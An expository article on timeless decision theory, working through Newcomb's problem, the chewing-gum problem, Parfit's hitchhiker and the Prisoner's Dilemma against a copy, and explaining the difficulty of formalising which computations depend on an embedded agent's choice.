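# Timeless decision theory and why it was hard to formalise for an agent inside its own world

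## Newcomb's problem, two standard theories, and an agent that is part of the world

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the computation that makes its decision, wherever that computation runs or somebody predicts it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), wrote it up in 2009 and 2010. He meant it to resolve a long dispute between two older theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act whose physical effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it picks the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its doing that act.

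An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. The probabilities have to depend on the act in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying changes his chance of passing. CDT and EDT both avoid this mistake, and they agree in ordinary cases like this one. They can disagree when an act is a sign of something that it does not cause.

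### Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of this kind, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A predictor with an excellent record offers an agent two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has forecast the choice, put the million in box B if and only if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left.

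| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking only box B is that players who did so have received $1 million, while those who took both boxes have received $1,000, and there is no reason to expect the next player to be an exception.

Philosophers call the case for taking both boxes a dominance argument. The money is already in place, so taking both yields $1,000 more in each column of the table, and nothing the agent does now can change which column applies. Causal theorists grant that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational, a claim that is itself disputed.

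Newcomb's problem makes EDT look good, at least to anyone who wants the million. Another problem makes it look bad. In the usual version, the smoking lesion, an imaginary lesion causes people both to love smoking and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, swapped smoking for chewing gum, because real smoking does cause cancer and readers find that hard to set aside. In his version, researchers first find that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. Then a second study shows that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and gives these death rates:

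| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

Gum protects people in both rows because the saliva from chewing kills the bacteria that form the abscesses, as a test-tube experiment shows. Chewers die more often only because the gene gives people both the abscesses and the taste for gum. News that a friend has started chewing gum is therefore alarming, since it suggests she has the gene, even though the gum itself helps her.

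The headline death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for abstainers don't quite fit the table. Chewers include carriers, who die at a rate of 89%, and non-carriers, who die at 8%, so their overall rate cannot exceed 89%. By the same reasoning, the rate among abstainers cannot fall below 11%. These one-point differences don't affect the argument.

### Causal graphs and surgery

Yudkowsky used causal graphs, as formulated by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to say exactly where CDT and EDT differ. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to a direct effect. The parents of a variable X are the variables with arrows into X.

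His example is a slippery sidewalk. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Drawing the arrows this way commits one to a claim about probabilities, namely that the probability of any full state of affairs is a product in which each variable depends only on its parents:

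p(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(wet | rain, sprinkler) · p(slippery | wet)

Suppose there is a 25% chance that it is summer. In summer, the chance of no rain is 80% and the chance that the sprinkler is on is 30%. If the sprinkler is on and it is not raining, the chance that the sidewalk is wet is 99%, and a wet sidewalk has an 80% chance of being slippery. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 4.8% chance that it is summer, it is not raining, the sprinkler is on, and the sidewalk is wet and slippery.

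The factor for wetness does not include the season. Once someone knows whether it is raining and whether the sprinkler is on, also knowing the season does not help them predict whether the sidewalk is wet. Rain and the sprinkler together "screen off" the season from the wetness.

Someone who finds the sidewalk wet should think rain more likely, but someone who has just poured a bucket of water on it should not. The graph captures this difference through an operation called surgery, which sets the variable "wet" directly, deletes the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes only the variables downstream. In the formula, this means removing the factor p(wet | rain, sprinkler) and leaving the rest alone. The sidewalk becomes slippery, while the probabilities of rain and of summer stay the same. Pearl writes a probability after surgery as p(y | do(x)) and a probability after observation as p(y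 | x).

### What the two theories advise

With this notation the two theories differ by a single symbol. For an act a and possible outcomes x with utility u(x):

EDT: EU(a) = Σ u(x) · p(x | a)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ u(x) · p(x | do(a))

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor who is right 99% of the time in Newcomb's problem. With dollars standing in for utility, an EDT agent calculates the expected value of each act conditional on taking it. If it takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the box is full, so the expected value is $990,000. If it takes both, there is a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, so the expected value is $11,000, and the agent therefore takes one box.

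A CDT agent needs a causal graph to evaluate its choice. In Yudkowsky's graph, the agent's state of mind at 7 a.m. is a parent of both the prediction, which determines what goes into box B, and the choice at 8 a.m. Surgery on the choice cuts its link to the earlier state of mind, so the agent's probability q that box B is full is the same for either act. Taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so the CDT agent takes both for every value of q. Yudkowsky remarks that an evidential theorist would call this "the cleverest argument ever devised for predictably losing $999,000". If the CDT agent knows what kind of agent it is, it will also expect to find box B empty.

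In the chewing-gum problem the gene is a parent of both the chewing and the abscesses, and the chewing is a further parent of the abscesses. The two calculations are:

EDT: p(death | chew) = Σ p(gene status | chew) · p(death | gene status, chew)

CDT: p(death | do(chew)) = Σ p(gene status) · p(death | gene status, chew)

To use invented proportions, suppose half the population chews gum, and 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carry the gene, so that half of all people carry it. The EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about whether it carries the gene. It calculates a death rate of about 85% for chewing and 15% for abstaining, so it abstains. The CDT agent uses the population's 50% chance of carrying the gene for both acts. It calculates 48.5% for chewing and 55% for abstaining, so it chews, which seems plainly right.

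Evidential theorists have an answer, the "tickle defence" of the philosopher Ellery Eells. An agent who feels an urge to chew gum already has the bad news about the gene. The urge screens off the chewing from the gene, so chewing adds no further bad news, and the EDT agent may as well chew. For agents who cannot read their own urges, Eells proposed a more elaborate version in which the agent treats its tentative decision as evidence, reconsiders, and repeats this until the decision settles, though it may never settle. Eells concluded that an EDT agent reasoning this way would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the defence loses the answer that made EDT attractive.

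Many people want to take one box and also chew the gum. Nozick challenged them to explain the difference, since in both cases a background fact that the act cannot influence matters far more than the act does. Yudkowsky's preliminary answer is that a CDT agent who knew about Newcomb's problem before the predictor made its forecast would bind itself to take one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill box B. The agent would never have a reason to bind itself against chewing gum. The two problems therefore differ even by causal reasoning, and Yudkowsky built TDT to recommend both taking one box and chewing the gum from a single rule.

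### A copy and a hitchhiker

The structure of Newcomb's problem also appears, without a predictor, in the Prisoner's Dilemma when an agent plays against an identical copy of itself. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. A CDT agent holds the copy's act fixed and defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way and also defects. An EDT agent cooperates, because its own cooperation is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed the connection by describing defection as taking a transparent box that contains a thousand dollars. If an agent declines to take it, the agent's partner receives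 a million dollars in an opaque box. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that the copy doesn't have to be perfect. Against a partner who matches the agent's act 90% of the time, EDT's expected payoff is $900,000 for cooperating and $101,000 for defecting.

CDT and EDT both do badly in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named for the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values its survival at $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent keeps the money because paying can no longer cause its rescue. An EDT agent also keeps it, because it already knows it is safe and paying would only indicate that it will be $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee this in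 the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there. EDT fails here because the agent conditions on having reached the city before it chooses, which is not why it fails in the chewing-gum problem.

### An agent inside its world

In each of these cases, a philosopher outside the problem has already listed the options, drawn the graph and marked one node as "the choice". Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that doesn't need this help. It would take a description of an environment and of one of the agents within it, and return the best action available to that agent. Naturalising a decision theory means stating it in this form, with the agent as part of the world.

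In related work on prediction, Bensinger, in *Naturalized Induction*, contrasts naturalised reasoners with "Cartesian" ones, which assume a strict boundary between themselves and their environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call an agent without such a boundary "embedded" and explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, so he can consider what each input would produce and choose the best. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and it may contain copies of her. She has no function to feed inputs into, and the action she takes is itself a fact about her environment.

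Now suppose that Emmy's world is deterministic, so there is exactly one action she is going to take. Calling that action the best means comparing it with actions she will never take, and a formal procedure has to define what "would happen" if she took each of them. A complete description of the world doesn't supply that definition, because it contains only what does happen.

EDT uses the conditional probability p(x | a), which is p(x and a) divided by p(a). If the description implies that the agent will not do a, then p(a) is zero and the formula gives 0/0. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore stipulate that an EDT agent does not consider actions of probability zero. They note that, as a result, an EDT agent certain from the start that it will take both of Newcomb's boxes does take both.

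Adding a little randomness avoids division by zero, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost sure to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been damaged and should pay a good deal to have itself reset. The best action can therefore look worse than the poor one, because the agent would take it only if it had been damaged.

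Older formal theories avoid all this by leaving the agent out of its own model of the world. In Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences, and the agent assigns probabilities to states but never to its own acts. The post *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* instead recommends a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which puts the agent back into the model by treating "I choose X" as a proposition with a probability like any other. But this framework also excludes whatever the agent considers impossible, so an agent that is sure of its choice cannot assign a value to the alternatives.

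CDT avoids division by zero because surgery can set a variable to a value that it would never have taken. But the graph must represent the agent's action as a single node, and an accurate description of a computer contains transistors and electric currents, with no node labelled "action". Somebody has to decide which part of the machine to treat as the action and where to cut the graph, which is hard if the program is running on several machines at once. Treating the decision as an indivisible node also loses information. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that might overheat. Some of its actions take more computation than others, and a graph without the transistors may leave out the effects of that computation.

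Even with a good graph, the agent has to identify itself in it. *Naturalized induction*, an Alignment Forum post about this difficulty (separate from Bensinger's entry), describes two similar agents with the same goals in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing the first agent's button creates 1 unit of value, and pressing the second's destroys 50. A reasoner knows that the first agent is an instance of itself. A CDT agent should press if the second agent is not also an instance of itself, but should not press if it is, because it might then be either one. An EDT agent refrains in both cases, provided that the two agents' choices are closely enough correlated. CDT's recommendation thus depends on which physical objects count as "me", and the CDT formula has no term specifying which ones do.

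For people, these problems are mostly curiosities. Researchers thinking about programs took them more seriously, because others can copy a program or read its code to predict what it will do, which routinely puts it in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein also thought that anyone who cannot formally state what the best decision is, even in theory, is probably not ready to build a machine that approximates it.

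## The timeless view: choosing the output of a computation

A CDT agent evaluates an act by intervening on one physical event in its causal graph, such as its own hand reaching for a box. A TDT agent intervenes on the result of a calculation, which may appear in several places at once. Yudkowsky's argument for this change starts with an example that involves no decision, which shows that a causal graph sometimes needs a node for an unknown mathematical result. He then argues that an agent's own decision belongs in the graph as a node of this kind.

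### Two calculators

In a thought experiment, two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to compute 678 × 987 and display the answer at the same moment. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An observer has examined both machines, transistor by transistor, and is satisfied that they work and hold the right numbers. She has not done the multiplication herself, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she doesn't know which.

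She should give each display a 50% chance of showing 669,186. But she should not multiply her probabilities and conclude there is a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. Both machines are doing the same multiplication, so barring a fault they will agree. In Yudkowsky's example, she might pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, and another $1 for a ticket worth $10 if Neptune shows 669,168, but she should not pay even ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if both happen.

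An ordinary causal graph gets this wrong. The obvious graph has arrows from the factory that made the calculators to each calculator, and from each calculator to its display. Suppose that neither of two variables causes the other, that someone knows all their common causes, and that she has seen none of their common effects. By the rules of causal graphs, her remaining uncertainty about one variable must then be independent of her uncertainty about the other. The observer has inspected the calculators completely, so the graph implies

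p(Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168) = 50% × 50% = 25%

This rule works well for most things. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2009, Yudkowsky compares the calculators to two envelopes sent from Earth to Mars and Venus. If the envelopes hold copies of the same letter, opening one tells you what is in the other. But if you read the letter, the common cause of their contents, before it went into the envelopes, opening them tells you nothing new. The calculators are different because you can know everything about the machines and still not know the product, so one calculator's answer still tells you what the other will show.

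Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The model now correctly assigns 50% probability to both displays showing 669,186, 50% to both showing 669,168, and almost none to the displays differing. Nobody observes this node directly, but people can learn its value from something downstream of it, such as a third calculator on the desk, and then infer what the distant displays will show. The node also helps to identify faults. If two calculators give 56,088 for 123 × 456 and a third gives 56,086, we would naturally conclude that the answer is 56,088 and the third calculator is wrong.

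Logical uncertainty is ignorance of something that already follows from what a person knows but that she hasn't derived. A reasoner who instantly saw every consequence of its beliefs would have none, so it would never need the extra node. Some statisticians would object that 678 × 987 is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to call it 50% likely to be 669,186. Yudkowsky replies that a die already rolled and hidden in an envelope is just as fixed, and people assign probabilities to that. On his view a probability measures someone's ignorance, and anyone forced to bet on the product would have to weigh the two answers somehow.

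Yudkowsky claims only that uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a cause, so the same graph can represent both. He does not think that a number exists somewhere outside space and physically acts on calculator screens.

This is hard to reject as an argument about belief. Someone could give up causal graphs altogether, but anyone who keeps their rules needs another common ancestor for the displays, and the observer has already accounted for all the physical ones. The argument doesn't explain where the 50% comes from when no helpful source has narrowed the answer to two possibilities. Yudkowsky sets that question aside and suggests "ask a human mathematician" as a stopgap.

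### The agent's decision as a node

The second step needs an agent that experimenters can copy exactly. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a person whose mind runs as a computer program in surroundings they can reproduce. At 7 a.m. they copy Andy and take the copy through Newcomb's problem, including a recorded announcement that the contents of box B are already settled. If the copy takes only box B, they put $1,000,000 in that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same announcement and makes his choice.

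Andy at 7 a.m. corresponds to the calculator factory. An onlooker could study his program line by line and still not know what he will choose, but she would be sure that he and the copy will choose alike. Her graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, for the same reason as in the calculator example. Arrows run from this node to what Andy does at 8 a.m. and to what the copy does, and another runs from what the copy does to the contents of box B. Yudkowsky calls a graph of this kind a timeless decision diagram.

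Copying simplifies the example, but the theory does not depend on it. If the predictor takes shortcuts that provably give the same answer as Andy's own reasoning, the same node can represent both. If the predictor is only very accurate, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error, which he admits is rather ad hoc. It is harder to tell in general which other computations depend on an agent's choice.

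Yudkowsky then introduces Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand of these games. When Bob sees a player take only box B, he expects it to contain a million dollars, and he is always right. On his own turn, he deletes the arrows into his own act from his causal graph, decides that the contents of the box have nothing to do with what he does, and takes both boxes. He has replaced a graph that predicted a thousand games correctly with one that would have failed to predict them. "Why does Bob think he is a special case?" Yudkowsky asks. Also, when Bob considers taking one box and finding it empty, he is imagining a world in which one computation has two different outputs, as if 678 × 987 were 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune.

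Yudkowsky stresses that people can use timeless diagrams to describe a problem without adopting his rule for choosing. A causal theorist could draw Andy's graph, including the extra node, cut it at the physical act at 8 a.m., and still take both boxes. A timeless decision theorist instead cuts the graph higher up, at the output of the computation, so that the act and the simulation both follow from that output.

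### The formula

The short version in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* begins: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The formal version is an instruction to choose the action A that maximises

Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is the utility of each one. The box and arrow are a philosopher's symbol for "if this were so, that would be so". Yudkowsky defines the symbol through surgery, which means setting the node on its left to the stated value and calculating the probability of what is on its right. The expression is therefore very close to the formula for CDT. In Pearl's notation, a CDT agent calculates with do(a), where a is a physical act, while a TDT agent calculates with do(this computation yields A).

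"This computation" is the evaluation of the formula itself, so the formula refers to itself. Yudkowsky handles this self-reference with a technique that goes back to the logician Kurt Gödel and lets a program contain a complete description of its own code.

"Rest of universe" stands for what the agent knows, and the agent conditions on it as an ordinary observation rather than setting it by surgery. The most important part is the computation's own starting state, which consists of the agent's code, preferences and initial beliefs.

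One reason for an agent to examine its own starting state is to avoid being misled by what its choice seems to reveal about its past. Genes, upbringing and recent experiences affect an agent's decision by making it the kind of agent it is. Once the agent has taken in what it can learn about these influences from its starting state, it learns nothing more about them from its choice.

The other purpose is to prevent an endless loop. To work out the consequences of its decision, an agent seems to need to predict that decision. Predicting it means running the formula, which requires another prediction, and so on. But once the starting state is given, the output is uncertain only because the result of the calculation is not yet known. The formula can then assume an output and trace what follows, without running itself to predict that output.

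The starting state determines the output, just as the calculators' wiring determines what they will display. The theory relies on the agent knowing the starting state but not yet knowing the output.

### Newcomb's problem in numbers

If the predictor certainly runs Andy's computation, setting the output to "one box" makes the copy take one box, so the predictor fills box B and Andy receives $1,000,000. Setting it to "both boxes" leaves box B empty and Andy receives $1,000, so he takes one box.

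Suppose he is less sure how the predictor works. Yudkowsky handles this with what he calls a gating variable, an extra node that stands for which computation the predictor is actually running. He gives no figures, but the arithmetic is easy to supply. Let q be the probability that the predictor runs Andy's computation. Otherwise it fills the box by some method that has nothing to do with his choice, and the box is full with probability r. With dollars standing in for utility:

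One box: $1,000,000 × q + $1,000,000 × (1 − q) × r

Both boxes: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − q) × r

The terms with r are the same in both lines, so they cancel. One-boxing is better whenever $1,000,000 × q is more than $1,000, which is to say whenever q is above 0.001. If r is one half, the figures are:

| Chance that the predictor runs Andy's computation | One box | Both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
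| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 90% | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 1% | $505,000 | $496,000 |
| 0.1% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

In the bottom row, the predictor's method has no connection with Andy's reasoning, and a TDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. In the row above, the predictor is right only 50.05% of the time, and the two options have the same expected payoff. One-boxing can therefore be the better choice even without a superhuman predictor, because the million is a thousand times what Andy gives up to get it.

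Yudkowsky accepts the point behind the standard complaint, that box B is already full or already empty and nothing Andy does can change that. He discusses a version by the writer Martin Gardner in which the agent can see a large whole number in box B and receives the million if the number is prime. The predictor chose a prime if and only if it expected the agent to take one box, and the agent can't test whether the number is prime. Gardner thought it obvious that no act of will could make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change their own decision either.

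For Yudkowsky, change means a difference in one thing between two times, like an egg that is whole at seven and broken at eight. A deterministic agent's decision has a single value, and so does everything that follows from it, so neither changes in this sense. The agent's deliberation still determines that value. He wants decision theorists to talk about determining outcomes rather than changing them, which is presumably where the theory gets its name.

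This removes one confusion, but it doesn't settle the argument by itself. A causal theorist can accept everything said about determinism and still hold that Andy determines only what his act physically causes. The claim that he also determines what the copy did an hour ago depends on the graph, and on cutting it at the computation.

### Chewing gum

In the chewing-gum problem, CDT already gives the sensible answer, but it relies on a false forecast. The CDT agent in the earlier example put its death rate from chewing at 48.5%, but people who choose to chew gum die far more often than that. In a follow-up post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky points out that the same mistake costs a CDT agent the million in Newcomb's problem, though it happens to do no harm in the gum case.

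A TDT agent first looks at its own preferences. Suppose a craving for gum is as good a sign of the gene as chewing was, so that an agent with the craving has a 95% chance of carrying the gene. This agent calculates a death rate of about 85% if it chews and 95% if it abstains. An agent that finds no craving has a 5% chance of carrying the gene, and calculates a death rate of about 12% if it chews and 15% if it abstains. Both agents chew, and both estimate their risk of death accurately.

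So far this is Eells's tickle defence, but the two theories differ on Newcomb's problem, where Eells's agent takes both boxes. Inspecting your own starting state tells you what there is to know about your genes, but not what the predictor's simulation did, because that depends on the result of a calculation you haven't finished. This is TDT's answer to Nozick's challenge. The gene is upstream of the computation, so surgery on the computation doesn't change it, but the prediction is downstream, so the agent recomputes it for each option.

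The answer works only if the agent can read its own preferences. Yudkowsky says that an agent without this ability falls outside the theory as he formulated it. This restriction matters because Eells worked out his more elaborate defence for exactly those agents.

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper treats the gum differently, first asking how the correlation between gum and the gene could survive. If everyone reasoned causally, everyone would start chewing gum as soon as the studies came out, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. Yudkowsky therefore supposes that people without the gene reason evidentially and avoid gum, while the gene makes its carriers reason in some other way. The gene determines which computation a person runs but doesn't affect what either computation outputs.

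Suppose a carrier considers avoiding gum. An evidential reasoner would think, "If I avoided it, I probably wouldn't have the gene." But everyone with the gene runs the same computation, so this reasoning requires that computation to have one output in this carrier and another in all the others. If the output were "avoid gum", all the carriers would avoid it. They would have more abscesses, and avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of good genes, so the carrier chews gum. The example is contrived, and it assumes that people who reason in similar ways are literally running one computation, but it shows how a TDT agent can share a computation with many strangers as well as with a predictor.

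### A copy and a hitchhiker

When a TDT agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, one computation produces both moves. Setting its output to "cooperate" gives each player $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" gives each $1,000, so the agent cooperates. It doesn't consider outcomes in which only one player defects. The payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem, and the same arithmetic applies when the agent isn't sure that its partner is a copy. Assuming the partner's move is independent if they don't share a computation, the agent should cooperate when the chance that they do is more than one in a thousand.

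The abstract of the 2010 paper states this result, and a longer abstract links it to "superrationality", the writer Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike should cooperate. But no section of the paper works through the case.

A comment by Wei Dai under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* comes closer, though he meant it as an objection. In Dai's game, two players who cooperate get 5 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. A TDT player knows that its opponent is equally likely to be another TDT player or a CDT player. If it cooperates, it can expect 2.5, since a TDT opponent also cooperates and a CDT opponent defects. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. So TDT players cooperate, and a CDT player facing one of them defects and gets 6.

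Dai concluded that anyone choosing a program to enter in this game should enter CDT, even someone who follows TDT. Yudkowsky found the example interesting but thought it might lie outside the class of problems he had designed the theory for. The other players in the game respond to how a program makes its decision as well as to the decision itself. He also said he had no settled account of which player "goes first" when each one's choice depends on the other's reasoning.

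In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver's judgment of the agent is a forecast of what the agent's computation will output in the city. At the cash machine, the agent can therefore reason that if it were to refuse, the driver would have left it in the desert. With the earlier figures, setting the output to "pay" gives a 99% chance of being alive and $1,000 poorer, worth $989,010. Setting it to "refuse" gives a 1% chance of a free ride, worth $10,000, so the agent pays.

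This calculation is odd because the agent is already in the city and knows that the driver rescued it. CDT and EDT agents keep the money for that reason. TDT needs a further rule here, which *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* supplies. During the surgery, the agent recomputes what the facts downstream of the computation would have been, even if it has already observed them. The formula's phrase "rest of universe" doesn't make this clear, and a reader who took it literally might have the agent hold its rescue fixed and leave without paying. The rule doesn't apply to facts that aren't downstream of the computation, such as the coin toss in a later puzzle called counterfactual mugging.

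### Why surgery and not inference

The AI researcher Gary Drescher had described how an agent can go wrong if it reasons without surgery, and Yudkowsky used his example. An agent reasoning this way supposes that it takes an action, uses its knowledge of the world and itself to infer what follows, and picks the action with the best consequences.

An agent can choose among actions A1, A2, A3 and so on, each worth the number in its name. It correctly values A7 at 7, then considers A6. It reasons, "I always choose the best action I can find, and I know that A7 is worth 7. So if I choose A6, then A6 must be worth at least 7." This inference is sound given what the agent knows about itself, but A6 is worth 6. The agent has derived a contradiction just by supposing that it chooses a worse action, so it can't use the result to compare its options.

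The trouble comes from reasoning backwards, from the choice to the agent's reasons for making it. Surgery prevents this by cutting the arrows leading into the output, including those from the comparison of values that would normally produce it. When a TDT agent sets its output to A6, it therefore infers nothing about why it would choose A6. It traces only what follows from A6, which is an outcome worth 6, and goes on to choose A7.

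Drescher replied under the post that TDT does avoid the mistake. He had meant the example to illustrate, more generally, that any reasoning about what would happen "if" an agent acted differently has to specify what stays fixed and what doesn't. Different specifications give different meanings to "if". On this reading, CDT and TDT differ in what they allow to vary with the choice. The example shows that an agent needs some such specification, but not that TDT's is the right one.

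### Picturing impossible worlds

CDT's surgery at least seems to describe something that could have happened, such as a hand moving left instead of right, but TDT's surgery requires supposing that a fixed computation returns something it does not return, which is impossible in any world. Yudkowsky acknowledges that every option a TDT agent considers, except the one it chooses, involves a logical contradiction.

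His defence is that the agent doesn't know which alternatives are impossible until it knows its choice. Before mathematicians proved Fermat's last theorem, they could reason about what would follow if it were false, and someone who hasn't multiplied 678 by 987 can plan for different answers. An agent that is still deciding can reason about its own output in the same way, as long as it allows even a tiny chance that further thought will change its answer. This defence doesn't work for Bob, because he already knows that the copy runs the same program. When he imagines the two disagreeing, he imagines a world that contradicts what he knows.

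Yudkowsky concedes that CDT, EDT and TDT are all unfalsifiable where they disagree, since they differ only over the consequences of acts not taken, which nobody can check. He offers four reasons for picturing those consequences as TDT does.

He begins with testability. Suppose a TDT agent normally takes one box but tries taking both once, out of curiosity. The predictor will have foreseen the experiment, and the agent will find $1,000, as it calculated. A CDT agent fares worse. If it knows that box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and knows nothing about its own coming choice, it may give itself a 63% chance of finding a million when it takes both boxes. It would then add a $100 side bet that pays five for one if box B is full. It would expect an average payout of $315, but would lose the $100 every time. It can avoid the bet if it knows itself well enough to expect an empty box. But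 then it must also expect to get nothing from taking only box B, and trying that once would prove it wrong.

Yudkowsky recognises that a causal theorist would ask for a different experiment, in which an outside force that the predictor did not foresee presses the one-box button for a CDT agent. The agent would find the box empty, as it said it would. Each side proposes the test that matches its own idea of what "doing otherwise" means. Testability therefore supports TDT only for people who already think that trying an option means deciding on it in the usual way, which is the natural meaning for most of us but is also the point in dispute.

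The next two reasons, both mentioned earlier, are that a timeless agent never imagines a world it can see is contradictory, and that it uses the same graph for itself as for anyone else in its place. Using the same graph seems the strongest reason of the four, because it requires only ordinary consistency in one's beliefs. But a causal theorist can answer that a graph for predicting an act and a graph for choosing one serve different purposes.

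Finally, agents who picture the alternatives this way end up with more money in problems like Newcomb's. Yudkowsky gives this a lot of weight, and whether it deserves that weight depends on which problems are fair tests of a decision theory.

### The missing algorithm

The section of the 2010 paper entitled "The Timeless Decision Procedure" is about a page long and describes the procedure in words. The agent works out which output of its own computation would lead to the best attainable state of the universe, and returns that output. Yudkowsky writes that he is delaying the formal version because he wants to add "some significant extra steps", related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. Roughly, an act is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that supposes it has finally decided on that act.

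He says the best way to justify these steps is to work through a problem that shows why they are necessary. The paper then turns to free will and determinism, and ends without the worked problem, the extra steps or the algorithm. Readers who want anything like a formula have to go back to the line from August 2009, which assumes a graph in which somebody has already marked everything that depends on "this computation".

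## Which computations depend on the agent's choice?

To use TDT, an agent needs a graph showing which computations have outputs that vary with its own. If a description of Newcomb's problem specifies that the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, anyone can draw that graph by hand. An agent working alone would have to construct it from what it knows about the world, and Yudkowsky never gave a method for doing so. People who tried to find one had trouble saying what it means for one computation to depend on another, and when two physical processes are running the same computation.

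### The gap in the 2010 paper

Yudkowsky acknowledged much of this. He left a human mathematician to assign the probabilities of different outputs, and he thought Bayesian networks, the probability models behind causal graphs, were "poorly suited" to uncertainty about mathematical proofs.

Yudkowsky's reason is that causal chains differ from chains of implication. Suppose A causes B and B causes C. Either step can go wrong, so someone who knows that A happened can still learn about C by checking B. If instead A implies B and B implies C, then knowing A settles C, and checking B adds nothing. Bayesian networks are good at tracking uncertainty that enters at each step, but the steps of a proof introduce no uncertainty. Yudkowsky wrote that combining the two kinds of uncertainty efficiently was beyond the scope of his essay.

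Yudkowsky did offer a couple of constraints. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If each implies the other, they have the same probability and can share a node. That covers a predictor who takes a provably reliable shortcut. He illustrates this with the young Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and who saw at once that the answer was 5,050. Gauss didn't add the numbers one by one, but his answer had to match the one he would have got by doing so.

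Neither constraint helps with a predictor who is right 999 times out of 1,000. A single node for both the prediction and the choice would be wrong, because they sometimes differ. Two unconnected nodes would be worse, because an observer who saw Andy take one box could then infer nothing about the contents of box B. The remaining option is an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction. Yudkowsky points it that way because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but not vice versa. This is surely right about Andy, but it is already a judgement about what depends on what, which an agent was supposed to get from the graph. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be "necessary to junk that solution" if anyone showed that the arrow led to absurd probabilities.

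### Drescher's digit of pi

Gary Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing a particular output for C, given the mathematics we currently know, lets us infer something new about D's output. In the simplest case, each possible output of C determines D's output exactly. He suggested that the theory might fall back on probabilities in other cases.

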